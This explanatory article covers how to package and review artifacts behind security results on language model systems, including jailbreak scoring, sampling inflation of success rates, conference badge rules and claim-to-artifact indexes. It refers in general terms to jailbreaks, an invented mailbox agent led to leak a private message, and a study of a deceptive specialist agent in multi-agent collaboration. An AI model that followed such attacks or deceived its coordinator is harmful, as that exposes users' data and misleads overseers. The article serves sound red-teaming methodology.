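# Reproducible artifacts for security research on language model systems: linking claims to evidence and giving reviewers access

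## What does it mean to check a security result about a language model system?

A language model system is software built around a large language model, an AI that replies to text with text. It may be a chatbot, a coding assistant, or an agent that reads email and operates other programs for its user. Security researchers attack these systems, build defences for them, and publish the results, mostly as rates of how often an attack worked or a defence stopped it. Readers can't check a rate from the text of a paper alone, because the evidence is in the code, prompts, logs and saved replies. Security conferences increasingly ask authors to share these materials. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

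In an invented example, a paper reports that "the attack succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts against model M", where M runs an office assistant with access to a mailbox. That sentence is a claim, meaning one checkable statement in a paper, usually a number, a comparison or a figure. To check it, a stranger needs seven things.

| Part of the experiment | What it means for the claim about M |
|---|---|
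| Model snapshot | The one fixed version of M that the authors ran, with its version identifier and the dates of access |
| Prompts | The attack inputs, the requests behind them, and the developer's standing instructions to M |
| Tool environment | The contents of the mailbox, the tools M could use, their versions and permissions, all as they stood before each attempt |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and the other parameters that control randomness, and the number of replies drawn per request |
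| Raw outputs | Every reply and every tool call from all 100 attempts, failures included |
| Scoring rule or judge model | The test for success; if a second model did the scoring, its version, instructions and threshold |
| Script | The code that turned the verdicts into "40 of 100" |

Each of these is an artifact, meaning anything beyond the paper's text that supports the paper's claims. The word also covers hardware, survey answers and machine-checked proofs, though studies of language models rarely include them. The list is long because the 40% depends on more than M. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) states formally that an observed rate of harm depends jointly on the model, the way testers provoked it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling procedure. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

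### One attack, many possible numbers

The same attacks can appear to succeed almost every time or almost never, depending on how replies are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Keyword matching gave one family of attacks 144 successes in 150 cases, because it counts any reply without certain refusal phrases as a success. A judge model, which rated how specific and convincing the replies were, counted 4. When the researchers read one model's 50 final replies, they found that 31 only put the request back into English.

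They add that judges can be compared fairly only if they all score the same saved replies. The paper states that its judges did, but the thesis behind it doesn't fully specify which replies each judge received, so only the files could settle whether the replies were the same.

Some judges are much better than others. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The best one, JADES, wrongly passed 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second. For the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakBench, precision on the second set was 64.7%, so more than a third of the "successes" it counted were failures according to the human labels. (Mu ran five of the six on the same underlying model, so the figures compare scoring methods and not the judges exactly as released.)

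What such errors do to a headline number is a matter of arithmetic. If *a* is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × *a* + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − *a*).

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reports that its own panel of judge models missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Suppose a judge with those error rates had scored the invented claim. A reported success rate of 40% would then correspond to a true rate of about 4.6%. MLCommons tuned its panel to miss few hazardous replies, warns against reading its absolute rates as precise, and uses them to grade systems against a fixed reference. Readers can't make this correction if a paper reports "40 of 100" without its judge's error rates.

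"Attempts" is ambiguous too. The authors may have sent 100 requests once each, or sent each of 100 requests ten times and counted a success if any of the ten replies passed. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 5% and *K* = 10 this is 40%, so the authors could honestly make the invented claim about an attack that fails 19 times in 20.

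In real experiments, sampling more replies per request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to the model Llama 2 with no attack. Their judge model found no successes with one reply per request, but with 100 replies per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published comparison in which a new attack scored 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the older one had only one. They also found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the computation out of the accompanying code. These problems often can't be fixed later unless the authors logged their experiments in fine detail.

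Access to the prompts lets readers check whether a test measured anything dangerous. Because another group had published its benchmark's prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues could read the ten "harmful" ones in its political activities category. They judged that answering one would clearly break the provider's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

The model's name is not enough to identify it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) points out that one product name can cover several snapshots, and treats the exact endpoint version, commit ID or access date as essential. An agent's surroundings matter as much. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of the field, reports that identical prompts and models can lead to different behaviour when the agent's memory or the replies of its tools change. The review also separates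 three outcomes that papers tend to group together as success. In the mailbox example, M might repeat the attacker's words, choose a tool the user never asked for, or send out a private message. Repeating the attacker's words in forty runs would be a much weaker result than sending out a private message in forty runs.

*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) has most of these parts. It compares 13 models from six providers on AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The researchers set the temperature to zero and judged success by fixed rules for each task, applied to the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls. An appendix lists model identifiers, access dates and sample counts, and the analysis runs on stored logs.

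### Recomputing, reproducing, replicating

With the parts in hand, a stranger can check the claim about M in three ways, and they differ in what they can prove.

Recomputing takes the fewest resources and requires no calls to M. The checker applies the scoring rule and the script to the frozen evidence, meaning the stored inputs and outputs of the original runs, and sees whether the result is again 40. If a judge model did the scoring, the checker can count its stored verdicts, or read the replies and dispute the verdicts. It is fair to demand an exact match at this level. A match proves that the number follows from the files, but it cannot prove that the files came from M.

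An independent group reproduces the result by running the experiment again with the authors' artifacts. The model generates new outputs, so an exact match would be a coincidence. If the true success rate is 40% and the attempts are independent, about 95% of reruns of 100 attempts will have between 30 and 50 successes. A rerun with 34 successes therefore supports the claim, while one with 12 needs an explanation, which may be fraud, error, or a provider's update to the model.

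Replicating a result means that another group builds everything itself, including the attack code, prompts and scoring, and still finds the effect. Of the three kinds of check, only replication can expose a mistake in the authors' own tools.

These definitions follow *Artifact Review and Badging* from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional body in computing, except that ACM has no separate word for recomputing. ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it was swapping the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other sciences, so on badges issued before mid-May 2020, each term has the other's current meaning.

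Results are hard to reproduce even when researchers share their artifacts. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and supplied artifacts. Five of these artifact packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

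### The three badges

Conferences assign this checking to an artifact evaluation committee, whose reviewers usually start work after the conference has accepted the paper. The practice began as a voluntary process at ESEC/FSE 2011, a software engineering conference. Krishnamurthi's *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* reports that the organisers invited artifacts for all 34 accepted papers and received 14, of which 7 met or exceeded the committee's expectations. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, by Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, dates the first committees at security conferences to 2017, at WiSec and ACSAC, followed by USENIX Security in 2020 and ACM CCS in 2023.

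A paper that passes earns one or more badges. The badges are defined in nearly the same words in USENIX Security's *Badges* and in the 2027 rules of IEEE S&P, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The *Artifacts Available* badge certifies that anyone can retrieve the files from a permanent public archive. USENIX Security does not require the files to be functional, correct or documented for this badge, so a package for the claim about M could earn it even if its script does not run.

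*Artifacts Functional* certifies that the files work and match the paper. The committee checks that the artifact is documented, includes all the key components the paper describes, and has working scripts and data. IEEE S&P also requires the artifact to work on machines other than the authors' own.

*Results Reproduced* means that the committee itself obtained the paper's main results using the artifact, within an allowed tolerance. The committee does not have to reproduce every number in the paper. For long experiments, IEEE S&P accepts a scaled-down version if the authors justify it convincingly.

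Neither conference has a badge for replication, although ACM's scheme does. This matters because a committee that runs the authors' artifact also relies on the authors' test for success. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited artifacts that use language models to confirm software flaws. Chen ran 30 checks on software whose flaw had already been repaired, and in 20 of them the artifact still reported the flaw. A committee can run such an artifact without error and get the published number every time.

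### Why this evidence is hard to package

Researchers who write a paper on faster compilers can usually publish everything they used. Security researchers in other areas have long faced obstacles to doing so, and USENIX names some in its 2026 call for artifacts: licences, non-disclosure agreements, interview transcripts, and exploits for unpatched flaws. Work on language model systems can run into several of these obstacles at once, often in the same log file.

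First, the evidence may be a working attack. Of the 100 transcripts behind the claim about M, a checker most needs to see the same 40 that the authors have most reason to withhold. *GRAD* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls attack inputs and execution traces dual-use because they help defenders test systems but may also help others misuse them. It also says that anyone who shares such material should protect credentials and personal information, because an agent's trace records whatever the agent handled, which can include an access key or a private conversation.

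In *Beyond Reproducibility*, a study of 1,388 published security artifacts, Rani and Rossow (2026) observe that evaluation committees test whether an artifact works but do not systematically check whether it is safe to release. The risks they name include passwords and keys left in the code.

The other obstacle is that researchers often do not control the model they test. They cannot archive a commercial model, and its provider may change or retire it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) provides its code, prompts and model outputs, but warns that exact numbers may shift with provider updates, even at temperature 0.

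Readers of *Log-To-Leak* (2026), a study of agents that use outside tools, can inspect the tasks and test the scoring code without an account. For a full run, they need their own access to the models and services, because the package contains no credentials, accounts or model weights. Two of the live services may return different content than they did during the study, and some secondary comparisons are hard to recompute because the researchers left out part of the material.

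Authors who want strangers to check their claims under these conditions need a package with four parts. The claim-to-artifact index is a table that links each claim to the files, command and expected output that support it. The reproduction manifest is a machine-readable record of the commands, settings, versions, environment and file paths behind the results. It also includes a hash of each file, which is a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes. The anonymised archive is the copy that reviewers receive, with everything that identifies the authors removed. The record of omissions lists what the authors cannot release, why, and what evidence they supply instead.

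## What must authors hand over, to whom and when?

USENIX Security now requires authors to provide most of that package when they submit the paper. For the 2025 symposium, they could wait until after acceptance. IEEE S&P and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) still ask for artifacts only after acceptance and let authors decline. The required package and its deadline therefore depend on the venue.

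### How USENIX moved the deadline

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced an open science policy for the 2025 symposium that required authors to make their results public or explain why they could not. Authors listed in the paper what they would release, and after the decision on the paper, the artifact evaluation committee confirmed that all of it was public. USENIX warned that it would reject papers whose authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. In the first cycle, authors learned of their acceptance on 11 December 2024 and had until 16 January 2025 to hand over the files.

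A year later, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) required artifacts to be submitted with the paper, so that reviewers could use them while judging it. Each paper also needed a separate Open Science appendix listing its artifacts, how to access them and the reasons for any omission. After acceptance, authors gave the evaluation committee two links, one to the anonymous files the reviewers had used and one to a permanent copy under the authors' names. The committee checked that the two corresponded, and a paper that failed this check lost its acceptance. Because the files already existed, USENIX could set a shorter deadline, and authors notified on 4 December 2025 had one week.

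USENIX still requires the appendix for 2027 and has added three days after the paper deadline for authors to anonymise and upload their files. Authors may not change the files during the freeze that follows.

The wording has also become milder. In 2026 USENIX "required" authors to share artifacts at submission; in 2027 it "encourages" them to release everything reviewers need, as far as confidentiality allows. Acceptance still depends on public release of every submitted artifact that can be public, but this condition doesn't cover artifacts that authors leave out. Authors must explicitly explain those omissions. However, the 2027 call for papers no longer includes the 2026 warning that reviewers who reject the explanation can make authors choose between submitting the files and having the paper rejected.

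USENIX has also stopped taking replication papers, which it invited in 2026, so researchers who rebuild someone else's experiment from scratch have lost one place to publish the result.

### One cycle, date by date

The second cycle for 2027 is still open. The dates below come from USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which the organisers revised in July. Each deadline passes when the day has ended everywhere on Earth.

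| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 January | Authors register the paper with a fixed title, author list and topics |
| 26 January | Authors submit the paper, with the artifact's anonymous address in its Open Science appendix |
| 29 January | Last day to upload files; the freeze begins |
| 9 March | Authors of papers rejected early hear the decision |
| 8–15 April | The remaining authors answer their reviews |
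| 6 May | Authors hear the final decisions |
| 18 May | Last day for a shepherd, a reviewer who supervises small corrections, to approve them; the anonymous files must stay online until now |
| 3 June | Final papers due, with a permanent link under the authors' names |
| 11–13 August | Symposium in Denver |

The call has no date for the committee's check of public availability. In the second cycle of 2026, authors had one week after the decision to submit the permanent copy, and the committee announced its verdict two days before final papers were due.

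The anonymous files must stay online and unchanged for 109 days, from 29 January to 18 May, so all reviewers judge the same evidence and authors can't repair a log after a reviewer finds a gap in it. If a reviewer asks in April for failed attempts that the authors left out, the authors can describe them in their answer but can't add them to the archive. If the provider of a commercial model retires it in March, reviewers still have the stored replies.

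The three extra days are risky for anyone who uses them to check results. Suppose the authors check the invented claim about M by running their script on the final files on 28 January, and get 39 successes instead of 40. They can't correct the paper, which closed two days earlier, and changing the files to give 40 would be fraud. USENIX has published no instruction for this case. The 2026 *Call for Papers* for the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) requires authors to withdraw the paper if it and the files disagree. Authors are safer if they recompute every number before the paper deadline and keep the three days for removing names and uploading.

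ACM CCS tried the same grace period in the second of its two 2026 cycles, with stricter penalties than any in the USENIX call. The chairs reject a paper without review if its link leads to empty or dubious files after the deadline, or if the authors update the files later. They recommend hosts that provide official timestamps, so that authors can show when they last changed the files.

### Two reviews, with different rules on names

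Authors often confuse paper review with artifact evaluation. Both may involve the same files, but different people carry them out under different rules. At USENIX, the two processes compare as follows.

| | Paper review | Artifact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the decision on the paper | After acceptance |
| Who opens the files | Program committee members assigned to the paper | At least two members of the artifact evaluation committee |
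| Who stays anonymous | Authors and reviewers (double-blind) | Reviewers only (single-blind) |
| What the readers decide | Whether to accept the paper | Whether the files are public and, if the authors wish, whether they work and give the paper's results |
| Changes to the files | None after the freeze | Expected during the optional checks |

USENIX may reject a paper in the first review if its archive contains the authors' names, because submissions must be properly anonymous. Authors don't need to remove their names for the second review, because the evaluators know who they are. The evaluators stay anonymous and write to the authors through the submission site when an installation fails or an instruction is unclear. According to USENIX's *Submission instructions* for 2026, this exchange lasts about four weeks, and authors should improve the artifact during it. The version that earns a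 badge may therefore differ from the one reviewers based their decision on.

Reviewers stay anonymous in both settings, so authors must not track them. Web analytics on a project page could reveal a reviewer's location or employer. For paper review, ACM CCS forbids personal websites, Google Drive and cloud storage that authors can easily alter, and asks for hosts that don't show authors their visitors' IP addresses. USENIX recommends Anonymous 4OpenScience, a service that displays a code repository without its owner's name. Its links expire, so authors should choose an expiry date later than the end of the review.

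Artifact evaluators may receive a working attack before the public does, and they are usually junior to paper reviewers. In its *Call for AEC Members* for 2027, NDSS expects mainly experienced graduate students and postdocs.

### What binds the reviewers

Paper reviewers at USENIX must treat artifacts as strictly as they treat the manuscript. Only reviewers assigned to the paper may open its artifacts, and only to evaluate the paper. Members of the artifact committee must keep the files confidential during and after the evaluation and may not keep any part of them. At ACM CCS, a reviewer who shares an artifact or downloads it for personal or professional use may lose their committee seat and be banned from later service or submissions.

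ACM CCS also forbids reviewers to give any part of a manuscript, including code, to an outside AI service, because the service might store it or train on it. The conference protects artifacts the same way it protects manuscripts, so a reviewer presumably can't paste the transcripts from M into a public chatbot for a summary. Taken literally, the ban might also stop reviewers from rerunning the experiments, because a rerun sends the authors' prompts to the company that operates M. The chairs probably did not intend that, but their rules have no exception for it.

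Such promises cover reviewers' conduct but can't secure the software that stores submissions. On 16 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP, the site that many computer science conferences use for peer review. HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) reports that the attacker accessed the PDFs and attachments of about 500 papers submitted to ACM CCS. The attacker could not see the separate records of authors and reviews, and ACM CCS reported that the breach happened before it had assigned any papers to reviewers. HotCRP has since fixed the flaw.

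Keeping an artifact on another site would not have fully protected it. ACM CCS requires authors to print the artifact's anonymous address in the paper, so anyone who steals the PDF can follow the link. Authors whose files could do serious harm should plan for a leak when they decide what to submit.

### The other conferences

IEEE S&P's artifact evaluation rules barely changed from 2026 to 2027. Evaluation is optional, starts after acceptance and is single-blind, and at least two committee members examine each artifact. For 2027, IEEE S&P warns that its evaluation period is shorter than at other conferences, so authors need to watch their email and answer promptly. Code should run on public research infrastructure, such as the shared academic clusters CloudLab and Chameleon, so that evaluators and later readers can use the same kind of machine. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for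 2026 limits each experiment to one day, and authors must scale down any that would take longer. Authors who need special hardware must give the committee anonymous access to it.

NDSS sets the same one-day limit but assumes an ordinary desktop computer, which its *Call for Artifacts* for 2026 defines as a machine with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory, running software available free of charge. If that is too small, authors arrange anonymous remote access to a larger machine, either their own or rented. Participation is still optional for 2027. In the current autumn cycle, NDSS took artifacts until 16 November 2026 and announces its decisions on 29 December.

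Few experiments with language models fit on the NDSS desktop. At two bytes per parameter, even a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, fills all 16 GB of memory and leaves no room to run it. Recomputing a result such as "40 of 100" from stored replies needs only a text file and a short script. An author who packages frozen evidence can therefore let evaluators check the arithmetic on any laptop and keep the remote machine for the rerun.

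ACM CCS has submission rules similar to those of USENIX. A paper that relies on an implementation, an experiment or a dataset needs artifacts. Reviewers may reject it if they can't evaluate a central contribution because files are missing and the authors haven't convincingly justified leaving them out. If material is too large to host anonymously, such as a dataset over 1 GB, authors may supply a representative subset and explain how it preserves the evaluation. If the material can't be reduced, the chairs may offer storage. Artifact evaluation after acceptance is optional.

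Smaller conferences have also adopted the appendix, but with weaker requirements. ACM AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 lets authors meet the requirement with only an anonymous link.

| Conference | When authors hand over files | Check after acceptance | Limit on experiments | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Within three days of the paper deadline, or they explain why not | Availability compulsory, the rest optional | None in the call | A condition of acceptance where release is possible |
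| ACM CCS 2026 | With the paper; three days' grace in the second cycle | Optional | None in the call | Encouraged |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | After acceptance, if they take part | Optional | One day on public infrastructure (2026 rule) | Expected of those who take part |
| NDSS 2027 | After acceptance, if they take part | Optional | One day on a desktop computer (2026 rule) | Encouraged (2026 rule) |

### Who pays for the model?

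Many of these experiments run on a commercial model that charges for each request. The calls for artifacts from USENIX, IEEE S&P and NDSS don't specify who pays when an evaluator repeats an experiment, and neither does the ACM CCS call for papers. The *Call for Artifacts* for ACM CAIS, a 2026 conference on AI systems, allows authors to include proprietary models and asks for artifacts that run on ordinary hardware, but it has no rule on paid requests either.

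The nearest precedent is for rented computers. Security conferences publish much of their guidance on a shared website, secartifacts. Its *Evaluator guide* accepts commercial clouds such as AWS only if they are absolutely necessary and the authors are willing to pay. Evaluators and authors then agree on when to start and shut down machines, to keep the bill low. By analogy, the authors who make the claim about M would pay for the requests, estimate the cost in advance and set a spending limit.

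If reviewers use an access key from the authors' own account, the provider may show the authors when each request arrived. The conferences forbid authors from monitoring reviewers in this way. The key might also identify the authors during double-blind review. A separate account controlled by the chairs would avoid both problems, but none of these conferences promises one.

PoPETs, a privacy technology journal with an annual symposium, asks authors to supply a simplified version of a long experiment, with less training data or fewer passes over it, according to the 2025 guidance on secartifacts. Under the journal's 2026 guidance, authors should still document the full run and its expected results. The 2025 secartifacts page also gives a rule of thumb that a result counts as reproduced if the reviewers' figure is within 5% of the published one.

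That tolerance is too narrow for a success rate based on 100 attempts. Within 5% of 40 means 38 to 42 successes. If M's true rate is exactly 40% and the attempts are independent, a rerun will fall outside that range about 61% of the time. PoPETs does let reviewers check instead whether their results agree qualitatively with the claim. Authors should still state a tolerance that suits their sample size before the evaluation begins, because a reviewer who knows only the 5% rule may mistake chance variation for a failure to reproduce the result.

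### Where the final files must live

An anonymous link is suitable only during review. Afterwards, USENIX and IEEE S&P require authors to deposit the artifact in a repository built for permanent storage. Both recommend Zenodo, a general research repository run by CERN, and also accept FigShare, Dryad and Software Heritage, an archive of source code. Neither venue accepts GitHub or a personal website as the only place an artifact is stored. For paper review, however, ACM CCS discourages Zenodo because its ordinary use reveals who uploaded the files.

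IEEE S&P doesn't accept GitHub as a permanent archive because owners can delete a repository or make it private at any time. CGO, a compiler conference, objects that owners can also change the contents after the deadline, so later readers can't assume they have the files the committee saw. IEEE S&P also rejects a Zenodo page that only links to GitHub, because the archive must contain the files themselves. Authors may also keep a copy on GitHub, where users can report faults and get updates. USENIX automatically checks the links in artifact appendices, and secartifacts' *Tips* for its 2026 authors list an address on GitHub or a personal site as an error to fix.

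Each deposit on Zenodo, FigShare or Dryad receives a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the record even if its web address changes. On Zenodo and FigShare, authors can choose between two kinds. A version-specific DOI always leads to one version of the files, while a concept DOI stands for all versions together and normally opens the latest. (Dryad keeps a single DOI when authors update the content.)

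The choice of DOI affects which files a reader finds. Suppose version 1 of the deposit for the claim about M includes a script that gives 40 successes. During the optional evaluation, a committee member finds a fault in the script, and the authors deposit version 2, which gives 38. If the paper cites the version-specific DOI for version 1, readers can still get the files behind the published number but may never learn of the correction. If it cites the concept DOI, they get the corrected script, whose result contradicts the paper, and have to look through the version history to find out why.

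USENIX recommends the version-specific DOI to authors who seek only the *Artifacts Available* badge. Those who go on to the optional checks should give the concept DOI, because the final paper is due before those checks begin and the files may still change. Authors then don't have to update the link, but the printed reference is less exact. They can fix this by naming the version behind the paper's numbers next to the concept DOI.

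### Should sharing be compulsory?

One reason to require artifacts is that reviewers need the files to judge a reported rate. If sharing is voluntary, the authors with the weakest evidence have the most reason to withhold it. NDSS argues that published artifacts also help later researchers build on a study, use it as a comparison and settle cases its authors never considered. Requiring artifacts seems to get more of them released. An online tally titled *USENIX Security* lists 142 evaluated artifacts for 2024 and 394 for 2025, the first year of the new policy.

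The first objection is that the rule makes more work for authors. Since 2026, everyone who submits to USENIX has had to prepare an artifact, even if reviewers then reject the paper. The organisers have responded by asking for less at the start. The compulsory check covers only availability, the deadline for the optional badges falls after the final paper is due, and the 2027 grace period keeps the work of anonymising files out of the last days of writing. This makes the rule easier to follow, but it also lets authors comply by submitting code that does not run.

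Reviewers' time is even scarcer. NDSS estimates that each artifact review takes 10 to 15 hours and assigns each committee member five a year, or 50 to 75 hours of unpaid work. At that rate, fully evaluating all 394 USENIX artifacts from 2025 with two reviewers each would have taken roughly 8,000 to 12,000 hours. According to its *Call for AEC Members* for 2025, USENIX instead split the process into two phases to accommodate the new requirement, so that only authors who want the further badges receive the longer reviews. This does not limit the work of paper reviewers, who now receive an artifact with most submissions, and USENIX does not specify how much of it they should examine.

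Companies object that they can't publish proprietary models or customer data. USENIX accepts a justified omission but expects the remaining files, and its 2026 rules let evaluators examine confidential material that will never be public. NDSS also let authors have private artifacts evaluated in 2026. IEEE S&P will wait for a delayed release, but it refuses to evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public. Its position is easier to defend if a badge is meant to serve readers, because they can't use files that only two anonymous evaluators have seen. The USENIX and NDSS approach gets more industrial work checked, but readers have to trust the committee.

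Mirkovic and Balenson (2026), one of whom chaired artifact evaluation at IEEE S&P that year, make a more basic criticism in *Living Artifacts*. They credit evaluation with making artifacts better and more available, but find that researchers don't yet reuse them more. They want artifacts that start easily on public research infrastructure and that other teams can extend in new versions. A frozen deposit on Zenodo meets only part of that aim. It preserves the evidence for one paper's claims, but someone new to the work still has to figure out which files belong to which claim.

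## How does a claim-to-artifact index work?

Authors can spare newcomers that work by providing a claim-to-artifact index, a table with one row for each claim. A checker finds the claim's row, runs the command listed there and compares the output with the expected value. The row for the invented claim about M might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the claim about M | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | C1 | A name that still works after the authors renumber their tables |
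| Exact wording and place | "The attack succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts against model M"; abstract and main results table | Fixes what the checker has to confirm |
| Result file | The 100 saved replies, tool calls and verdicts | Leads the checker to the evidence |
| Script and command | One line to paste into a terminal | Shows how the evidence becomes the number |
| Expected value | 40 successes, 60 failures, no missing attempts | Allows a comparison without a search through the paper |
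| Tolerance | None when recomputing; 27 to 53 successes in a rerun | Separates chance variation from a real mismatch |
| Time and hardware | Ten seconds on a laptop; for a rerun, two hours and paid access to M | Helps the checker decide what to attempt |
| What the evidence does not support | Anything about other models, other assistants or later versions of M | Keeps readers from stretching the result |

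The expected value includes the failures because a script could still print 40 successes if ten failed attempts were missing. The rate would then be 40 in 90 instead of 40 in 100, and a checker who looked only for "40" would miss the error.

The rerun range is wider than the 30 to 50 successes mentioned earlier, which assumed that M's true rate is exactly 40%. In practice the authors know only that they saw 40 successes in 100 attempts, and chance affects both their run and the rerun. For *n* independent attempts with an observed rate *p*, about 95% of reruns should differ from the original by no more than

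1.96 × √(2*np*(1 − *p*))

successes. Here that is 13.6, which gives 27 to 53.

The authors have to write the last field themselves because no command can produce it. It is the part of the row that helps people who will never run anything.

### The older artifact appendix

Security conferences already had a simpler version of this table. In an artifact appendix, authors label the paper's main claims C1, C2 and so on, label the experiments E1, E2 and so on, and list the claims each experiment supports. USENIX (2022) published that year's appendices as a separate volume, and most are no longer than two pages.

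Jallow and Bugiel used the numbered format for *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (2025), which repeats earlier security research on code from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Their Zenodo record has 18 claims and six experiments. Experiment E4 covers claims C9 to C12. For each experiment, they describe the setup, what to run and the expected results. Several of their notebooks have a sentence from the paper directly above the code that reproduces the result, so a checker can compare the two without switching documents.

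Grouping claims under experiments keeps the appendix short, but claims in the same group may need different kinds of evidence. In E4, a notebook produces the numbers for C9, C11 and C12, but C10 has no script. C10 is about how accurately an older tool detects insecure code, and two researchers labelled the results by hand, so a checker can only read the labels in their spreadsheet. With one row per claim, the authors would have to state this next to C10.

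The record also shows why each row should list time and hardware. Six of the 18 claims need a database that can take a long time to load, because its largest table is about 123 GB. A checker with one free afternoon could start with the other 12. The instructions require an OpenAI access key only for experiment E1.

secartifacts, the shared guidance website, now asks authors for something close to an index. Its checklist for the *Results Reproduced* badge includes the exact commands for each claim and the approximate resources, such as "5 minutes, 1 GB of disk space". Authors must also document their scripts well enough for others to see that they correspond to the claims, because "merely producing the right output is not enough". Otherwise a script that simply prints "40" would pass.

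USENIX's automated check of these appendices is much shallower. It checks the links and looks for missing sections, page numbers and the wrong badge images. A person still has to judge whether experiment E4 supports claim C9.

### Two baselines in one paper

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) organises its whole package around a claim-to-artifact index. For each result, the index points to the result files, run directories, metric tables, figure inputs, commands and environment notes. The paper is a good example of why readers need such an index, because the same few numbers appear in it with different meanings.

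The paper is about teams of language model agents. Several specialists each hold part of the evidence for a question and pass information from it to a coordinator, which answers. In text collaboration, the specialists send short messages. In latent collaboration, they also send their KV cache, the internal numerical state that a model builds up as it processes text. Brito and Baquero ran both methods on 65 test records with Qwen3-4B. They scored the answers by exact match, the share that agree fully with the answer key, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

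With no attack, latent collaboration had an exact-match accuracy of 0.338 in one run and 0.323 in another. With 65 records, each correct answer adds 1/65, or about 0.015, so three decimals are enough to recover the counts, which are 22 correct answers in the first run and 21 in the second.

The 22 comes from the main clean run, which compares latent with text collaboration. The 21 comes from a clean branch in each attack script, added to compare attacked and unattacked answers from the same run. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because the model always output its most likely next word, and two repeats of the main clean run gave identical predictions. The cause is probably in the code or the setup.

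Text collaboration without an attack got 15 of 65 records right, and so did latent collaboration when one specialist was instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The advantage of latent over text collaboration is therefore 22 − 15 = 7 records, or 0.108 in accuracy, while the attack lowers latent collaboration's score by 21 − 15 = 6 records, or 0.092. A reader who uses the wrong baseline gets each difference wrong by one record.

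The two rows below would prevent the mix-up. Their file names, commands, running times and rerun tolerances are invented, and everything else comes from the paper.

| Field | Row C1 | Row C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "full-KV latent collaboration reaches EM/F1 0.338/0.486" (the sentence then gives 0.231/0.369 for text collaboration) | "the paired full-set delta is -0.092 EM" |
| Place | Abstract; table of clean results | Section on attacks; table of attack results |
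| Compared runs | Latent and text collaboration, both from the main clean run | Attacked and clean latent collaboration, both from the attack run |
| Result file | `runs/clean_main/answers.jsonl` | `runs/attack_false/answers.jsonl` |
| Command | `python compare.py clean_main latent text` | `python compare.py attack_false attacked clean` |
| Expected value | 22 and 15 correct of 65; difference +7, or +0.108 | 15 and 21 correct of 65; difference −6, or −0.092 |
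| Tolerance | None when recomputing; two records per condition in a rerun on other hardware | The same |
| Time and hardware | Under a minute on a laptop; for a rerun, an hour on the authors' AMD Radeon 8060S graphics processor | Under a minute on a laptop; for a rerun, two hours on the same processor |
| What the evidence does not support | A clear advantage in exact match, since the 95% interval runs from −0.015 to +0.231 | A clear loss of accuracy, since the 95% interval runs from −0.200 to +0.015; any result for the larger Qwen3-8B, on which the authors did not test this attack |

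Any paper that compares conditions should add a "compared runs" field to the usual list, because a value alone can't identify the run it came from. If the rerun tolerance is even one record, counts of 22 and 21 are treated as the same result, and only the run directory distinguishes them.

The same problem occurs elsewhere in the paper, where the choice of baseline determines whether a defence appears to reduce performance. The defence discards a specialist's cache if the cache fails an integrity check. With this defence, the team matches the main clean run's exact-match score of 0.338. Its F1 score is 0.476, which is 0.010 below the main clean run (0.486) but slightly above the clean branch of the attack run (0.471).

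The number 21 is also ambiguous, because it is the count of correct answers in two different runs. The abstract reports that removing one essential specialist turned 10 of 21 correct answers wrong, and a later section reports that the false specialist did so for 9 of 21. The runs had F1 scores of 0.463 and 0.471, so at least one answer differed between them.

### Why a row needs a tolerance

When four reviewers evaluated *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, two results differed from the numbers they expected. For claim C9, the notebook returned 30,359 insecure posts instead of 30,343. For C18, the reviewers found 874 violations of one kind instead of 2,070. The Zenodo record describes both as "slight mismatches", and all four reviewers awarded all three badges.

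The C9 mismatch is 16 posts, or 0.05%, while one number under C18 is 58% below the expected figure. The record includes no tolerance for either claim, so the reviewers had to decide what counted as close enough. Under the 5% rule of thumb from PoPETs, C9 would have passed and the C18 number would have failed.

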